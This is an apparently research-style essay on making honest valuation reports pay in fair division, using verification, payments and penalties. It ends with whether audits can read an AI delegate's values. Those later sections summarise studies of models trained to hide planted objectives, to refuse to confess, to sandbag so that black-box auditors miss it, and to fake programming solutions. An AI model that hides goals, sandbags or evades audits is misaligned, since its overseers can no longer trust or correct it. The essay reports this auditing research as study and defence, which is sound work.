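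The most important failure for fair division comes from how the other side uses the information. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, consider a buyer who can prove how much an item is worth to her before the seller names a final price. If she proves it, the seller charges exactly that amount. She therefore never gains by full disclosure, and the possible outcomes range from full disclosure to none. Ana would be in the same position if Ben could make her a final offer, with an equal split as the fallback. Once he knew that she values X at 70 points, he could offer her 71.4% of it, worth exactly 50 points to her, and keep 71.4 points for himself. Settling on a division rule before anyone opens a delegate prevents this.

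### An inspection that shows too much

Disclosure can also fail when revealing a useful fact would reveal a dangerous one too. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example from the theory of war. Country 1 offers country 2 a split of some territory, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 would gain by striking the right place but lose more by striking the wrong one, so it won't strike unless it knows where the weak point is. Inspectors who came to assess the army would also see the weak point.

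An example illustrates how this leads to war. Suppose the territory is worth 100, country 2 has a 30% chance of winning if it is weak and 60% if it is strong, and each side loses 10 by fighting. Country 2 then accepts any offer of at least 20 if weak, and at least 50 if strong. If country 1 thinks country 2 is less than 60% likely to be strong, its best offer is 20. A strong country 2 refuses and goes to war, expecting 50, while country 1 expects 30. Together they lose the 20 that a settlement would have saved.

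The strong country keeps the inspectors out, even though the inspection would be perfectly accurate. If it let them in, it would get an offer of 50, which is no more than it expects from war, and then lose, say, 15 to a strike on its weak point. If it could prove its strength without revealing that weak point, unraveling would work again, because country 1 would take a refusal as proof of weakness.

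An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), points out that AI systems may have the same problem. If a system can prove its preferences only by showing its source code, or all the weights of a network without cleanly separated parts, it may also show others how to exploit it. This is another reason to keep Ana's 70 and 30 in a separate file.

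### Disclosing only to those who have committed

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each player submits a *device*, such as a computer program, that determines who sees the player's private information and what action to take. Both can depend on the devices the other players submit. Country 2's device could admit the inspectors only if country 1's device commits to offering 60 to a strong country and to leaving the weak point alone. Country 2 then gets 60 instead of 50, and country 1 gets 40 instead of 30.

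They prove a *folk theorem*, a result that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. They show that the equilibria of the device game produce exactly the outcomes that are both *feasible* and *individually rational*. An outcome is feasible if some joint plan produces it, where the plan may use everyone's true information and a shared random draw. It is individually rational if each player, knowing only its own information, expects at least as much as it could get if all the others acted together to hold it down.

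The proof takes any such outcome as the target and constructs a device for each player. Each device checks whether every other device is the expected one. If so, it discloses its owner's information and carries out its part of the target. If one player has submitted a different device, the other devices disclose nothing to that player and carry out the punishment that limits that player's payoff. The deviator must then act without the other players' information and, by the second condition, expects a payoff no higher than the target's. So nobody gains by submitting a different device.

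This argument doesn't require incentive compatibility. The plan isn't incentive compatible, because a weak country 2 would prefer the 60 that the plan gives a strong one. But the theorem assumes that disclosures are true, so a weak country can only disclose that it is weak or refuse, and refusing triggers the punishment. Françoise Forges had proved a similar theorem in 2013 without verified disclosure, and there the outcomes did have to be incentive compatible. The difference matters when a buyer and a seller each have a private value for an item. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that efficiency and incentive compatibility can conflict in such bargains, but verified, conditional disclosure makes the efficient outcomes available.

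Devices that require an exact match are brittle, like programs that compare source code. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe a program that runs the other side's program to check whether it would disclose and cooperate. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each one discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. A deviator can exploit this, but gains at most the highest possible payoff times ((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), which is about 2% of that payoff when ε = 1%.

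The practical demands are much heavier. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time were transparent enough, and they offered the theorem as an ideal. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that agents may be unwilling or unable to reveal their strategies or source code, and that separately built commitments may be incompatible.

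A setup like the negotiation box could reduce how much each side has to reveal. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) and *Conditional Recall* (2025) describe similar arrangements that run AI agents in trusted execution environments. An inspector of this kind could report "strong" and then lose its memory of where the weak point is, so country 2 could share the first fact without the second, which it couldn't do by itself.

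### When only some declarations come under the check

An accurate check may cover only part of what people declare. *Mechanisms for Fair Allocation Problems* (Greco and Scarcello, 2014) takes this problem from Italy's national research assessment. Universities used researchers' scores of their own publications to choose up to three per researcher, and each publication could count for only one of its co-authors. The assessment agency scored the submitted publications but never looked at the rest.

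If only the values of allocated goods are checked, a claimant can lie undetected about goods that nobody receives. In one example, two claimants can each take up to three of eight goods. Two divisions tie for the highest total value, 51, and the first claimant gets 25 in one and 26 in the other. By underrating two goods, she ensures that the rule chooses the division where she gets 26. Nobody receives those two goods, so no one checks her figures for them. With slightly different values, the same lie also lowers the total from 51 to 49.

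The proposed remedy is a payment after the check. Suppose X and Y can't be split, and each of Ana's and Ben's points is worth €1,000. The best allocation gives Ana X and Ben Y, worth 130 points in total. Suppose also that the claimants arrive in a random order. If Ana comes first, she adds 100, because she could take everything. If she comes second, she adds 30, because the total rises from Ben's 100 to 130. Her average contribution, known as her *Shapley value*, is 65, and so is Ben's. X is worth 70 to Ana, so she pays Ben 5, and both end with 65.

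The calculation for Ana uses her checked values and Ben's declared ones, so her declaration affects only which goods the rule allocates. Greco and Scarcello prove that the goods in a best overall allocation are always enough to give any smaller group of claimants its best allocation too. An honest declaration therefore makes Ana's average as high as it can be, and the unchecked goods don't matter.

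The resulting rule is truthful, efficient and envy-free. Its payments sum to zero, and nobody loses by taking part. Earlier theorems show that no rule can combine these properties without verification. The rule also has no fines, so Ana's payment for a given allocation is the same whether or not her declaration matched the check. Greco and Scarcello avoided fines because a mismatch may be an honest error by the claimant or the inspector. An earlier version from 2012 assumed that the check catches every false declaration about an allocated good, and even under that assumption they thought fining professors over their self-assessments would start endless disputes.

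Truthfulness is still on that list. Because their check covers only the allocated goods, Greco and Scarcello still had to design a rule that encourages honesty, and it relies on payments. Without the payments, the rule is neither truthful nor fair. The values in their model are amounts of money that an inspector can work out from measurable facts, such as the quality of a paper. A claimant who values everything more highly therefore counts for more, unlike on a 100-point scale. Calculating the exact payments involves every possible group of claimants, more than a billion groups for 30 people, although Greco and Scarcello provide faster approximations.

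### When only one side is transparent

Suppose Ana and Ben use any bargaining solution that depends only on their utility functions and on what happens if they don't agree. Call an outcome *admissible* if an honest Ben would reach it with some possible partner. Stuart Armstrong's post *Lying in negotiations* shows that if Ana knows Ben's utility function and can lie about her own because he can't read it, she can get any admissible outcome she likes by pretending to be the partner with whom Ben would reach it.

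The theorem explains why Ana gets almost the same result by lying under two quite different rules. She gets 74.8 points under adjusted winner and 74.6 under maximum Nash welfare. The most she could get from any division that leaves Ben his 50 points is 75. The choice of rule matters to Ben when both sides are honest, but hardly at all when only he is transparent.

Some rules give claimants no reason to lie, because honesty already brings them the outcome they most prefer among those the rule allows. Armstrong's example is a random dictator, chosen by the kind of draw that Dai proposed as a fallback. An equal split of fixed regions also qualifies, as does Cole and colleagues' rule with deductions, so Armstrong's suspicion that the only such rules were variants of the random dictator seems too strong. But he was right that these rules sacrifice much of the gain from trade. His other suggestions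 include inspecting the opponent's code, refusing to deal with people who won't reveal what they value, and hiding one's own values.

People who use an AI delegate may find it difficult to hide their values. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had one AI agent shop for headphones and another sell them. They assigned each customer a maximum price between $50 and $500. Some buyer agents received a description of their customer, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a serious audiophile, with no price limit. Others received a limit in dollars and were told to keep it secret. A third agent then read the conversation and estimated the customer's maximum price.

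Across the 720 conversations, a customer whose assigned maximum was $100 higher got an estimate about $100 higher with descriptions, but only about $21 higher with secret numbers. When personal details were removed from the transcripts, the estimates still rose by $93 for every $100, because the way the agents shopped revealed the information. The student's agent, for example, hesitated over a $40 gap between two models. Ordering an agent to keep quiet can't prevent this, because it reveals the information by shopping the way its customer wants.

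The exact figures probably don't apply to real shoppers. All the agents were copies of one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which may help them read each other, and the experimenters labeled the maximum prices themselves. The contrast between the two kinds of instruction is more convincing and suggests that Ben should give his delegate numbers rather than a description of himself.

Numbers can leak too. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models as negotiators and found that they stated their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. For a simple rule-based negotiator, one sentence stating the limit cut the average gain from 0.70 of the best achievable to zero. Liu scripted the other side to exploit any such disclosure fully, which is harsher than how today's AI negotiators usually behave. Still, a delegate that discloses too much could make Ben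 transparent to Ana even if he never agreed to an inspection.

### What a perfect check leaves undecided

Even if the check is compulsory, complete and mutual, Ana and Ben still have to choose a rule. Ana prefers maximum Nash welfare, which gives her 70 points, and Ben prefers adjusted winner, which gives him 63.6. Both divisions are efficient and envy-free. Every efficient division from 50 points for Ana and 71.4 for Ben to 75 for Ana and 50 for Ben is also envy-free. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge the same gap in their theorem, because several outcomes may each have a claim to be fair, and devices that target different outcomes won't match. If Ana and Ben can see each other's values before they choose a rule, each can work out which fairness principle favors them most and argue for it.

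They also have to decide how much weight each of them gets, since one heir might have a larger entitlement than another. Maximum Nash welfare can allow for this by multiplying in a claimant's value more than once. If Ana's value is counted twice, she still gets X and Ben still gets Y. If it is counted three times, she also gets a sixth of Y, which gives Ben 50 points and her 75, slightly more than she could get by lying.

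They also need to know what happens if they fail to agree. Many bargaining rules maximise the product of the claimants' gains over that fallback, rather than the product of their total values. Suppose Ana already occupies most of the land. Without a deal, she would have 65 points and Ben 20, and the rest would be lost to the dispute. Such a rule gives Ana all of X and a quarter of Y, which is worth 77.5 points to her. Ben gets 45 points, less than a proportional share, although neither has lied.

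## How accurate must a check be to make honesty pay?

Any real check of Ana's values will make errors. The check's *detection rate* is the chance that it flags a lie, and its *false-alarm rate* is the chance that it flags an honest report. Whether it deters Ana from lying depends on both rates and on what she loses if it flags her. If that loss can be made large enough, even a check that is only slightly better than guessing will deter her.

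### Taxing people on their brain scans

Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, tested this with people. A public good, such as a security guard for a block of flats, benefits everyone in a group whether or not they pay for it. If each person's share of the cost rises with the value they report, they have a reason to understate that value. Economists proved in the 1970s that no rule based on reports alone can always choose efficiently while also making honesty everyone's best strategy, covering the cost exactly and leaving nobody expecting a loss.

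Ten volunteers each played 50 rounds in a brain scanner. In each round the researchers assigned the player either a low value for the good ($0 to $2) or a high one ($8 to $10), and the player reported "low" or "high". A classifier trained on the player's other 49 rounds predicted the value from brain activity recorded just after the value appeared on the screen. The group bought the good if the reported values totaled more than its cost of $5 per player. Each player then received their assigned value and paid a tax that depended on both the report and the prediction.

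| | Classifier predicts high | Classifier predicts low |
|---|---|---|
| Player reports high | Pays $1 | Pays $16 |
| Player reports low | Pays $30 | Receives $20 |

If the taxes came to more or less than the cost, the group shared the difference equally.

Let p be the classifier's accuracy. A player with a high value who reports it pays p × 1 + (1 − p) × 16 = 16 − 15p dollars on average. If the same player reports a low value, the average payment is 30p − 20(1 − p) = 50p − 20 dollars. Honesty is cheaper for that player when p is above 36/65, or about 55%. For a player with a low value, honesty is cheaper at any accuracy above 50%.

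The researchers told the players that the classifier had been right 60% of the time in an earlier trial. In the main experiment it was right 56% of the time. The players were asked to guess its accuracy and were paid more for closer guesses. Their average guess was 64%. They reported high values honestly 99.5% of the time and low values 96.5% of the time. The groups achieved 93% of the gains possible with perfect knowledge of everyone's values. The researchers calculated that the best possible rule without scans would have achieved 23%.

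The experiment is better evidence about the players' beliefs than about the scanner. At 56% accuracy, honesty saves a player with a high value only 40 cents a round, compared with $3 at 60%. The players got no feedback between rounds, so they couldn't discover this. The researchers had also told them that honesty would earn them the most and shown them the calculations. The near-total honesty is therefore good evidence that people respond to such an incentive once someone has explained it, but weaker evidence that they would find it for themselves. The researchers also assigned the values, using only two kinds, and reading someone's own preferences is probably harder.

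The classifier's error rates were worse than its 56% accuracy may suggest. It read 152 of the 264 high values correctly, so it would have caught a player hiding a high value 58% of the time. But it also read 109 of the 236 low values as high, so it contradicted an honest report of a low value 46% of the time. The mechanism could work with such a small gap between these two rates only because the researchers were free to set the taxes.

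### Making up for a weak signal with money

In a doctoral thesis, Krajbich (2011) proved a general version of the result. For any division rule and any signal that is at least slightly informative about each claimant's valuation, one can add payments that make honesty each claimant's best strategy, whatever the others report, without changing what honest claimants receive on average. The payments among claimants sum to zero.

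The construction uses a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that rewards forecasts so that an honest one earns the most on average. Each valuation makes some readings more likely than others, so reporting a valuation amounts to forecasting the reading. The designer scores that forecast and scales up the reward until it outweighs the largest possible gain from lying.

Suppose Ana's figure for X could only be 70 or 41, and the reading is right with probability p. She pays Ben an amount S whenever the reading contradicts her report. If she is honest, she pays (1 − p)S on average, and if she lies, she pays pS. Her lie gains her 11.15 points, so the payment has to satisfy

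(2p − 1)S > 11.15.

S must be worth about 14 points at 90% accuracy, 56 at 60%, and 558 at 51%. If a point is worth €1,000, 558 points is over half a million euros, and an honest Ana would have to pay that 49% of the time. Ben would owe her similar payments when his own readings were wrong, so she might break even on average, but few people would accept the gamble.

The theorem has several conditions:

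- There are finitely many possible valuations, and each produces a different pattern of readings.
- Claimants can't influence the reading, and don't know what it will be when they report.
- Money can change hands, and claimants care only about their average result. Economists call this second property *risk neutrality*.
- To guarantee that nobody expects to lose by taking part, no valuation's pattern of readings may be a blend of the patterns that other valuations produce.

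The condition about influence may be the hardest to meet with AI delegates, since a principal can retrain a delegate. The players in the scanner had to keep looking at the screen, but they were free to try to control their brain activity. The taxes gave them a reason not to, because an honest player earns more when the classifier is more accurate.

Krajbich also tested how people handle the gamble. Fifty students played a similar game in which a computer guessed their values with 80% accuracy. They reported honestly 98% of the time with a low value and 88% of the time with a high one. They also voted on whether to use the mechanism at all, and 22% voted against it when their value was low, even though they would gain from it on average. The thesis attributes such refusals to strong loss aversion, meaning that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Its own figures don't support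 this well. Only seven students were loss-averse enough for the mechanism to look bad to them, and only two of those voted against it, which leaves nine refusals unexplained.

Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design*, reach a similar result for *probabilistic verification*, where a claimant can tell any lie, the mediator catches each lie with some probability, and a liar who is caught loses a promised payment. If every lie carries some minimum risk of being caught, however small, large enough payments can make any rule truthful. With a 1% risk, Ana's payment would have to be worth 1,115 points. Their model has no false alarms. If honest claimants lost the payment as often as liars did, no payment would help.

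### When Ana can lose only her share

In many disputes, no such sums are available. Suppose a mediator can take from Ana at most the land she would have received. The figures below assume that she is risk-neutral and knows Ben's report.

If the check flags her and she forfeits everything, an undetected lie gives her 74.79 points and a detected one gives her nothing. Honesty gives her 63.64. With a detection rate d and no false alarms, lying is worse when

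(1 − d) × 74.79 < 63.64, so d > 14.9%.

A milder penalty gives a flagged claimant half of each region, worth 50 points. Ana then risks much less by lying, so the detection rate has to exceed 45% to deter her. False alarms raise both thresholds because they make honesty less rewarding.

| If the check flags Ana | Detection rate needed with no false alarms | With 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| She gets nothing | 14.9% | 19.2% |
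| She gets half of each region | 45.0% | 47.7% |

Some claimants can gain more from misreporting than Ana can. If one claimant wants only X and the other values both regions equally, the first can raise her share from 66.7 to 99.0 points by reporting 51/49. Deterring her takes a detection rate of about 33% under forfeiture and 66% under the milder penalty. A mediator who doesn't know the valuations in advance has to plan for claimants like her.

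Forfeiture works with a less accurate check, but false alarms hurt honest claimants more. With a false-alarm rate f, an honest Ana expects (1 − f) × 63.64 points. If f exceeds 21.4%, that is less than the 50 points she would get from an equal split with no check. This calculation assumes that forfeited land goes to neither claimant. If it went to Ben, he would profit from every alarm against her. The milder penalty has no such limit on f, because an honest claimant always gets at least 50 points.

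The brain-scan classifier's error rates show how much difference money makes. With a false-alarm rate of 46%, forfeiture would deter Ana from lying only if the detection rate were above 54%. The classifier's 58% would be enough, but an honest Ana would then expect only 34 points, so she would do better if the mediator ignored the check and split each region equally. Under the milder penalty, an honest Ana would expect about 57 points, but deterring her from lying would require a detection rate of about 70%, which the classifier doesn't reach.

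A lower detection rate is enough to deter a claimant who dislikes risk, but a lower false-alarm rate is also enough to make her reject the check. Suppose Ana's satisfaction grows with the square root of her points, so she would prefer a certain 26 points to an even chance of 100 or nothing. Under forfeiture, a detection rate of 7.8% would then keep her honest, but she would prefer the plain equal split once the false-alarm rate passed 11.4%.

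A heavy penalty can also be disproportionate to an honest mistake, which is why Greco and Scarcello avoided fines. In their payment scheme for research assessments, small errors change the result only slightly.

A mediator doesn't have to check everyone. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) consider students who mark their own home exams and a teacher who can retest some of them in class. Suppose a report would earn a grade t if nobody checked it, every honest student is guaranteed at least g, and the worst grade the teacher can give is −k. To deter false reports, the teacher must retest with probability (t − g)/(t + k). They prove that if a rule always makes honesty the best strategy and never marks an honest student down, it can't retest less without awarding more undeserved marks.

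Ana's figures, t = 74.79, g = 63.64 and k = 0, give 14.9% again. So a mediator with a perfect but expensive check could deter her by checking about 15% of such reports at random. If the check catches only 60% of lies, the mediator has to run it on about a quarter of those reports. Krajbich points out that where money is available, the payments can grow as the checks become rarer. A designer who scans one person in ten multiplies that person's tax by ten.

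### Small lies are harder to stop

So far the detection rate has been a single number, but most checks will catch a large lie more often than a small one. *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018) gives the example of a GPS logger, whose chance of catching a false location depends on how far it is from the true one. Smaller lies also gain Ana less, so a lower detection rate is enough to deter them.

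| Ana's report for X | Gain if undetected | Detection rate needed if she forfeits everything | If she gets half of each region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 0.6 | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| 65 | 3.0 | 4.5% | 18.2% |
| 60 | 6.4 | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| 50 | 9.1 | 12.5% | 40.0% |
| 41 | 11.2 | 14.9% | 45.0% |

These rates assume no false alarms. Suppose instead that a tool estimates Ana's figure for X with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 10 points. If the mediator flags any report more than 19.6 points from the estimate, 5% of truthful reports are flagged. The check catches a report of 41 about 83% of the time, so Ana won't risk it, but it catches a report of 66 only 7% of the time, hardly more often than it flags the truth. Under forfeiture, 66 is her best lie and raises her average from 60.5 points to 61.5. Under the milder penalty, her best lie is 60, which raises her average from 63.0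 to 66.6.

More accuracy would shrink these gains without removing them. As a lie gets smaller, its chance of detection levels off at the false-alarm rate, while the gain keeps falling in proportion to the lie, so some lie is always small enough to benefit the claimant. Krajbich describes the same obstacle for scoring rules. This obstacle is why the theorem requires a finite list of valuations. If valuations can vary continuously, the payments can only make the gain from lying negligible.

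A third experiment in the thesis shows how a finite list helps. Thirty students in groups of five had values from 1 to 20 for a public good, and the computer's reading could fall anywhere within 10 of the true value. Each student contributed the value they reported, plus a tax equal to the squared gap between report and reading, minus the average of the others' taxes. Without the tax, students understated their values by 5.5 on average and achieved 88% of the possible gains. With it, they understated by 0.02 and achieved 99.95%. This time, they did get feedback after every round.

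Understating by 1 saves a student 1 in contributions but adds an average of 1 in tax and slightly reduces the public good, so it never pays. Understating by 0.5 would save 0.5 and add only 0.25 in tax. The student would lose perhaps another 0.1 from the smaller public good but still make a profit. This problem didn't arise because the students could choose only whole-number values.

Some checks catch certain lies every time and miss others altogether. Economists call this *partial verification*, and the standard model comes from Green and Laffont's *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986). Suppose a mediator always catches lies of more than 5 points. Caragiannis and colleagues show that any rule that is truthful with this check is also truthful without it, provided that every valuation between two possible valuations is also possible, as on Ana's 0-to-100 scale. This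 is because a large lie can be split into small ones, and if no small lie benefits anyone, whatever their true values, the large lie can't either. They prove a similar result for elections with at least three candidates. Even if voters can lie only by swapping two neighbouring candidates in their rankings, the only truthful voting rules either let one voter decide or rule out some candidate from the start.

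This result concerns strictly truthful rules, which a mediator may not need. A check that limits Ana to 5-point lies cuts her gain from 11.2 points to 3.0, which is most of what Ben would want from the check.

### Which lies need catching?

A mediator can also save effort by ignoring lies that don't help the liar, which Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo (2019) call *harmless*. *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* takes rules that payments could make truthful and asks which lies a mediator would have to catch to make them truthful without payments.

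Their definition of harmless also fits Ana's case. With Ben at 40, Ana gets less of X if she reports above 70 and none of it if she reports below 40. Apart from a tie at 40, only reports from 41 to 69 are worth catching. If Ben's figure were 90, the harmful reports would lie between 70 and 90. Ana always gains by moving towards Ben's figure, so a mediator who has seen both reports knows which kind of lie to look for. A costly check is most useful when the two reports are close together, because at least one side may have shaded its figure.

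Checks can make adjusted winner truthful, although no payments could. Ana, whose true figure is 70, gets 6.4 points less by reporting it than by reporting 60, so a payment for reporting 70 would have to be worth at least that much to keep her honest. But a claimant whose true figure is 60 would lose only 5.5 points of land by reporting 70, so the same payment would tempt her to overstate. A check avoids this problem because it treats the two claimants differently even when they make the same report.

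Rules vary a lot in how much checking they need. Ceppi and colleagues describe an earlier result about a government that auctions business licences for cities and can verify that a company has enough stock to serve the cities it wins, which prevents overbidding. This check can replace payments in every rule that payments could make truthful if each company wants one particular set of cities, but not if companies would accept either of two sets. They also find that randomised rules that are truthful only on average over their random draws leave far fewer harmless lies than deterministic rules.

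### When a rule works because people lie

Partial verification also undermines a basic tool of the field, the *revelation principle*. According to this principle, a designer can use a truthful rule to achieve anything achievable with a rule under which people lie. If people would lie in a predictable way, the designer can build the lie into the rule and ask for the truth. Economists searching for the best rule therefore usually consider only truthful ones.

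Suppose a mediator is allocating access to a reservoir and wants only medium and large farms to have it. An inspector can tell a small farm from a large one, but can't tell a medium farm from either. If the mediator admits every farm that claims to be medium or large, small farms will get in by claiming to be medium. If she admits only farms that claim to be large, medium farms will get in by claiming to be large, but small farms can't, because the inspector would catch them. The second rule gives her the allocation she wants, but it relies on every medium farm lying.

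The usual repair, treating any farm that reports "medium" as if it had reported "large", would give small farms a treatment that was previously out of their reach, because they can report "medium" too. Green and Laffont, whose own example has the same structure, showed that the principle still holds if, whenever one type can pass for a second and the second for a third, the first can also pass for the third. When the principle fails, finding the best rule becomes much harder. Caragiannis and colleagues show that finding the cheapest rule of this kind is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, even if each type can pass for at most two others.

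*Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) recovers the principle by separating what a claimant reports from what she has to prove. A medium farm can truthfully report "medium", and the mediator then asks it to pass the inspection for large farms. A small farm that reports "medium" faces the same inspection and fails. The mediator gets the outcome it wanted without any farm having to lie.

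*Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) extends this to fallible tests. The mediator hears a claimant's report and then chooses a test, which the claimant passes with a probability that depends on their type. If every type has a single test that best separates it from all the others, the mediator can use the test for the reported type and loses nothing by ignoring the rest.

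In their model, a claimant can always fail a test on purpose. If only people who can play the piano pass a test, passing proves that someone can play, but failing doesn't prove that they can't. Ana's lie is to understate how much she wants X. The mediator might ask for evidence that X is important to her, such as records of what she has spent on it, but she can fail to produce them. A better test would ask her to back up the 59 points she claims for Y, perhaps by showing that she has turned down good offers for it. Someone who values Y at 59 is more likely to have such evidence than Ana, who values it at 30.

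Ana's thresholds are sharp because the rule and the penalty are fixed. A designer who can adapt the rule to the quality of the tests benefits more gradually. Ball and Kattwinkel study a seller who can partly verify which market segment a buyer belongs to. If the tests are useless, a seller with a single item does best by charging everyone the same price. As the tests improve, the seller can charge more to segments that value the item more, because a buyer who pretends to belong to a cheaper segment is increasingly likely to end up without the item. With perfect tests, the seller charges each buyer exactly what the item is worth to them.

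## Can present tools read what an AI delegate values?

Present tools can read an AI delegate's values only roughly. Researchers can predict a model's answers to some questions from its answers to others, and auditors often find an objective that someone has planted in a model. But recovering Ana's value of 70 from a delegate she doesn't want inspected is harder than either task. The main auditing benchmark also includes no honest models, so it can't be used to measure how often a tool would wrongly flag one.

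### Do models have values stable enough to read?

If a delegate's choices between X and Y changed every time Ben asked, it would have no valuation for him to check. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for stable preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their formula, an outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance that the model picks x over y is

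Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks x about 84% of the time.

This formula predicted choices the researchers had held back better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models and predicted an average of 94.4% of the held-back choices.

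Ana and Ben need to know how many points a delegate gives an outcome, as well as which outcome it prefers. A check that shows only that Ana's delegate prefers X to Y would catch her report of 41, which puts Y first, but not a report of 51, which gains her 8.8 of the possible 11.2 points. To find the number, Ben could offer the delegate a choice between X for certain and a chance of getting both regions. If it switches to the gamble when the chance reaches 70%, X is worth 70 points to it. This works only if the delegate values a gamble at the average of its possible results, and Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models come closer to doing so.

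A delegate could still answer such questions as though X were worth 41, so the more relevant result is that Mazeika and colleagues could also predict utilities from a model's internal activity, using a simple formula called a *linear probe*. In larger models, the probe was almost as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to choices. But they trained the probe on those same stated choices. If Ana's delegate consistently answered as though X were worth 41, a probe trained on its answers would learn to find 41. Ben would need a different experiment, which trains a probe on questions where the delegate has no reason to shade its answers and then shows that the probe still works for X and Y.

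### What happens when the question changes

Critics have mostly argued that these preferences are unstable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) accepts that the fitted utilities remain stable under superficial changes, such as translating the question, relabelling the options or adding unrelated text. But it argues that preferences shift with the context in which a developer deploys the model. Ben should therefore question Ana's delegate in the setting of the negotiation itself, although the delegate also has the most reason to distort its answers there.

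Even the order of the options can change a model's answer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices involving different time horizons. For horizons of one to five years, swapping the two options changed the answer more often than not in several model families. Mazeika and colleagues remove this bias by asking in both orders and combining the answers, but a delegate that always picks the first option then looks the same as one that values both options equally.

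A model's stated preferences may also fail to guide what it does. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also reports a gap between stated preferences and behavior, even though its predictions of pairwise choices were accurate.

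These studies concern a model's own preferences, whereas Ana's delegate should hold Ana's. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied models that estimate what a person would pay for things. Suppose a delegate estimates that Ana would pay €70,000 for X and €30,000 for Y. It should then also estimate that she would want €40,000 to swap X for Y. If it estimates €25,000 instead, no single valuation fits all three answers. From tests of this sort, Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' judgments.

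A somewhat inconsistent tool could still deter misreporting. The hypothetical tool in the previous section, whose error has a standard deviation of 10 points, catches a false report of 41 about 83% of the time. If changes of wording and context doubled the error to 20 points, the mediator would have to double the tolerance to avoid accusing more honest claimants, and the tool would catch the same lie only about 30% of the time. The detection rate needed to deter Ana is 19.2% if a flagged claimant forfeits everything and 47.7% if she still receives half of each region, so the less accurate tool would deter her only under the harsher penalty.

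### Finding an objective that someone has planted

Auditing studies come closer to Ben's problem, because the researchers know what is hidden and can score the auditor's answer. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a model trained to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues contrast this with another 2025 exercise, in which auditors who could only send inputs and read outputs failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

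Four teams are too few to give a reliable rate, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI investigator, run on Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to audit. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours and is trained not to confess to it. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic while behaving normally with everyone else. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

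Ordinary chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding a second AI model, which wrote many varied passages for the target to continue, helped most and raised the rate to 58.0%. This needed no access to the target's internal workings.

Tools with such access helped less. On one of the easier groups of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the two groups trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points.

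One of these tools, a *sparse autoencoder*, breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often recognise. In some of the models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, it picked out features about AI governance, and the investigator found the bias in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16. But for a model that faked solutions to programming problems, it picked out features about the format of such problems. The investigator still didn't work out what was wrong, so evidence from inside the model helps only if the auditor thinks of the right explanation for it.

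Another tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, but this cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to misbehaviour they weren't guilty of, which misled the investigator. If Ben used such a tool, an honest delegate might confess to a lie it hadn't told.

A newer method did better on a smaller test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and kept the seven that clearly showed their planted behaviour. The method, which trains the model further, uncovered the behaviour in all seven. A method that succeeds 65% of the time would do that in about one in 20 such tests, so the true rate could be well below 100%. The screening was a reasonable way to get a clean test, but it removed the models whose behaviour was hardest to see.

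### Would these rates keep Ana honest?

If a flagged claimant forfeits everything and honest claimants are never flagged, a detection rate of 14.9% is enough to deter Ana's best lie. AuditBench's success rates appear high enough, since the investigator averaged 22.2% across tools even on the hardest group of models.

But the success rate doesn't measure how often the investigator would wrongly accuse an honest delegate, because every model in AuditBench has something to find. The investigator always makes ten guesses, so it would make ten about an honest delegate too. If each guess had even a 3% chance of wrongly naming a misreport, independently of the others, the investigator would accuse about 26% of honest delegates.

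The table uses the success rates without adjustment and shows how often a check could falsely accuse Ana and still deter her from reporting 41.

| AuditBench result | Success rate | Highest false-alarm rate if she forfeits everything | If she gets half of each region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 50.6% | 23.6% |
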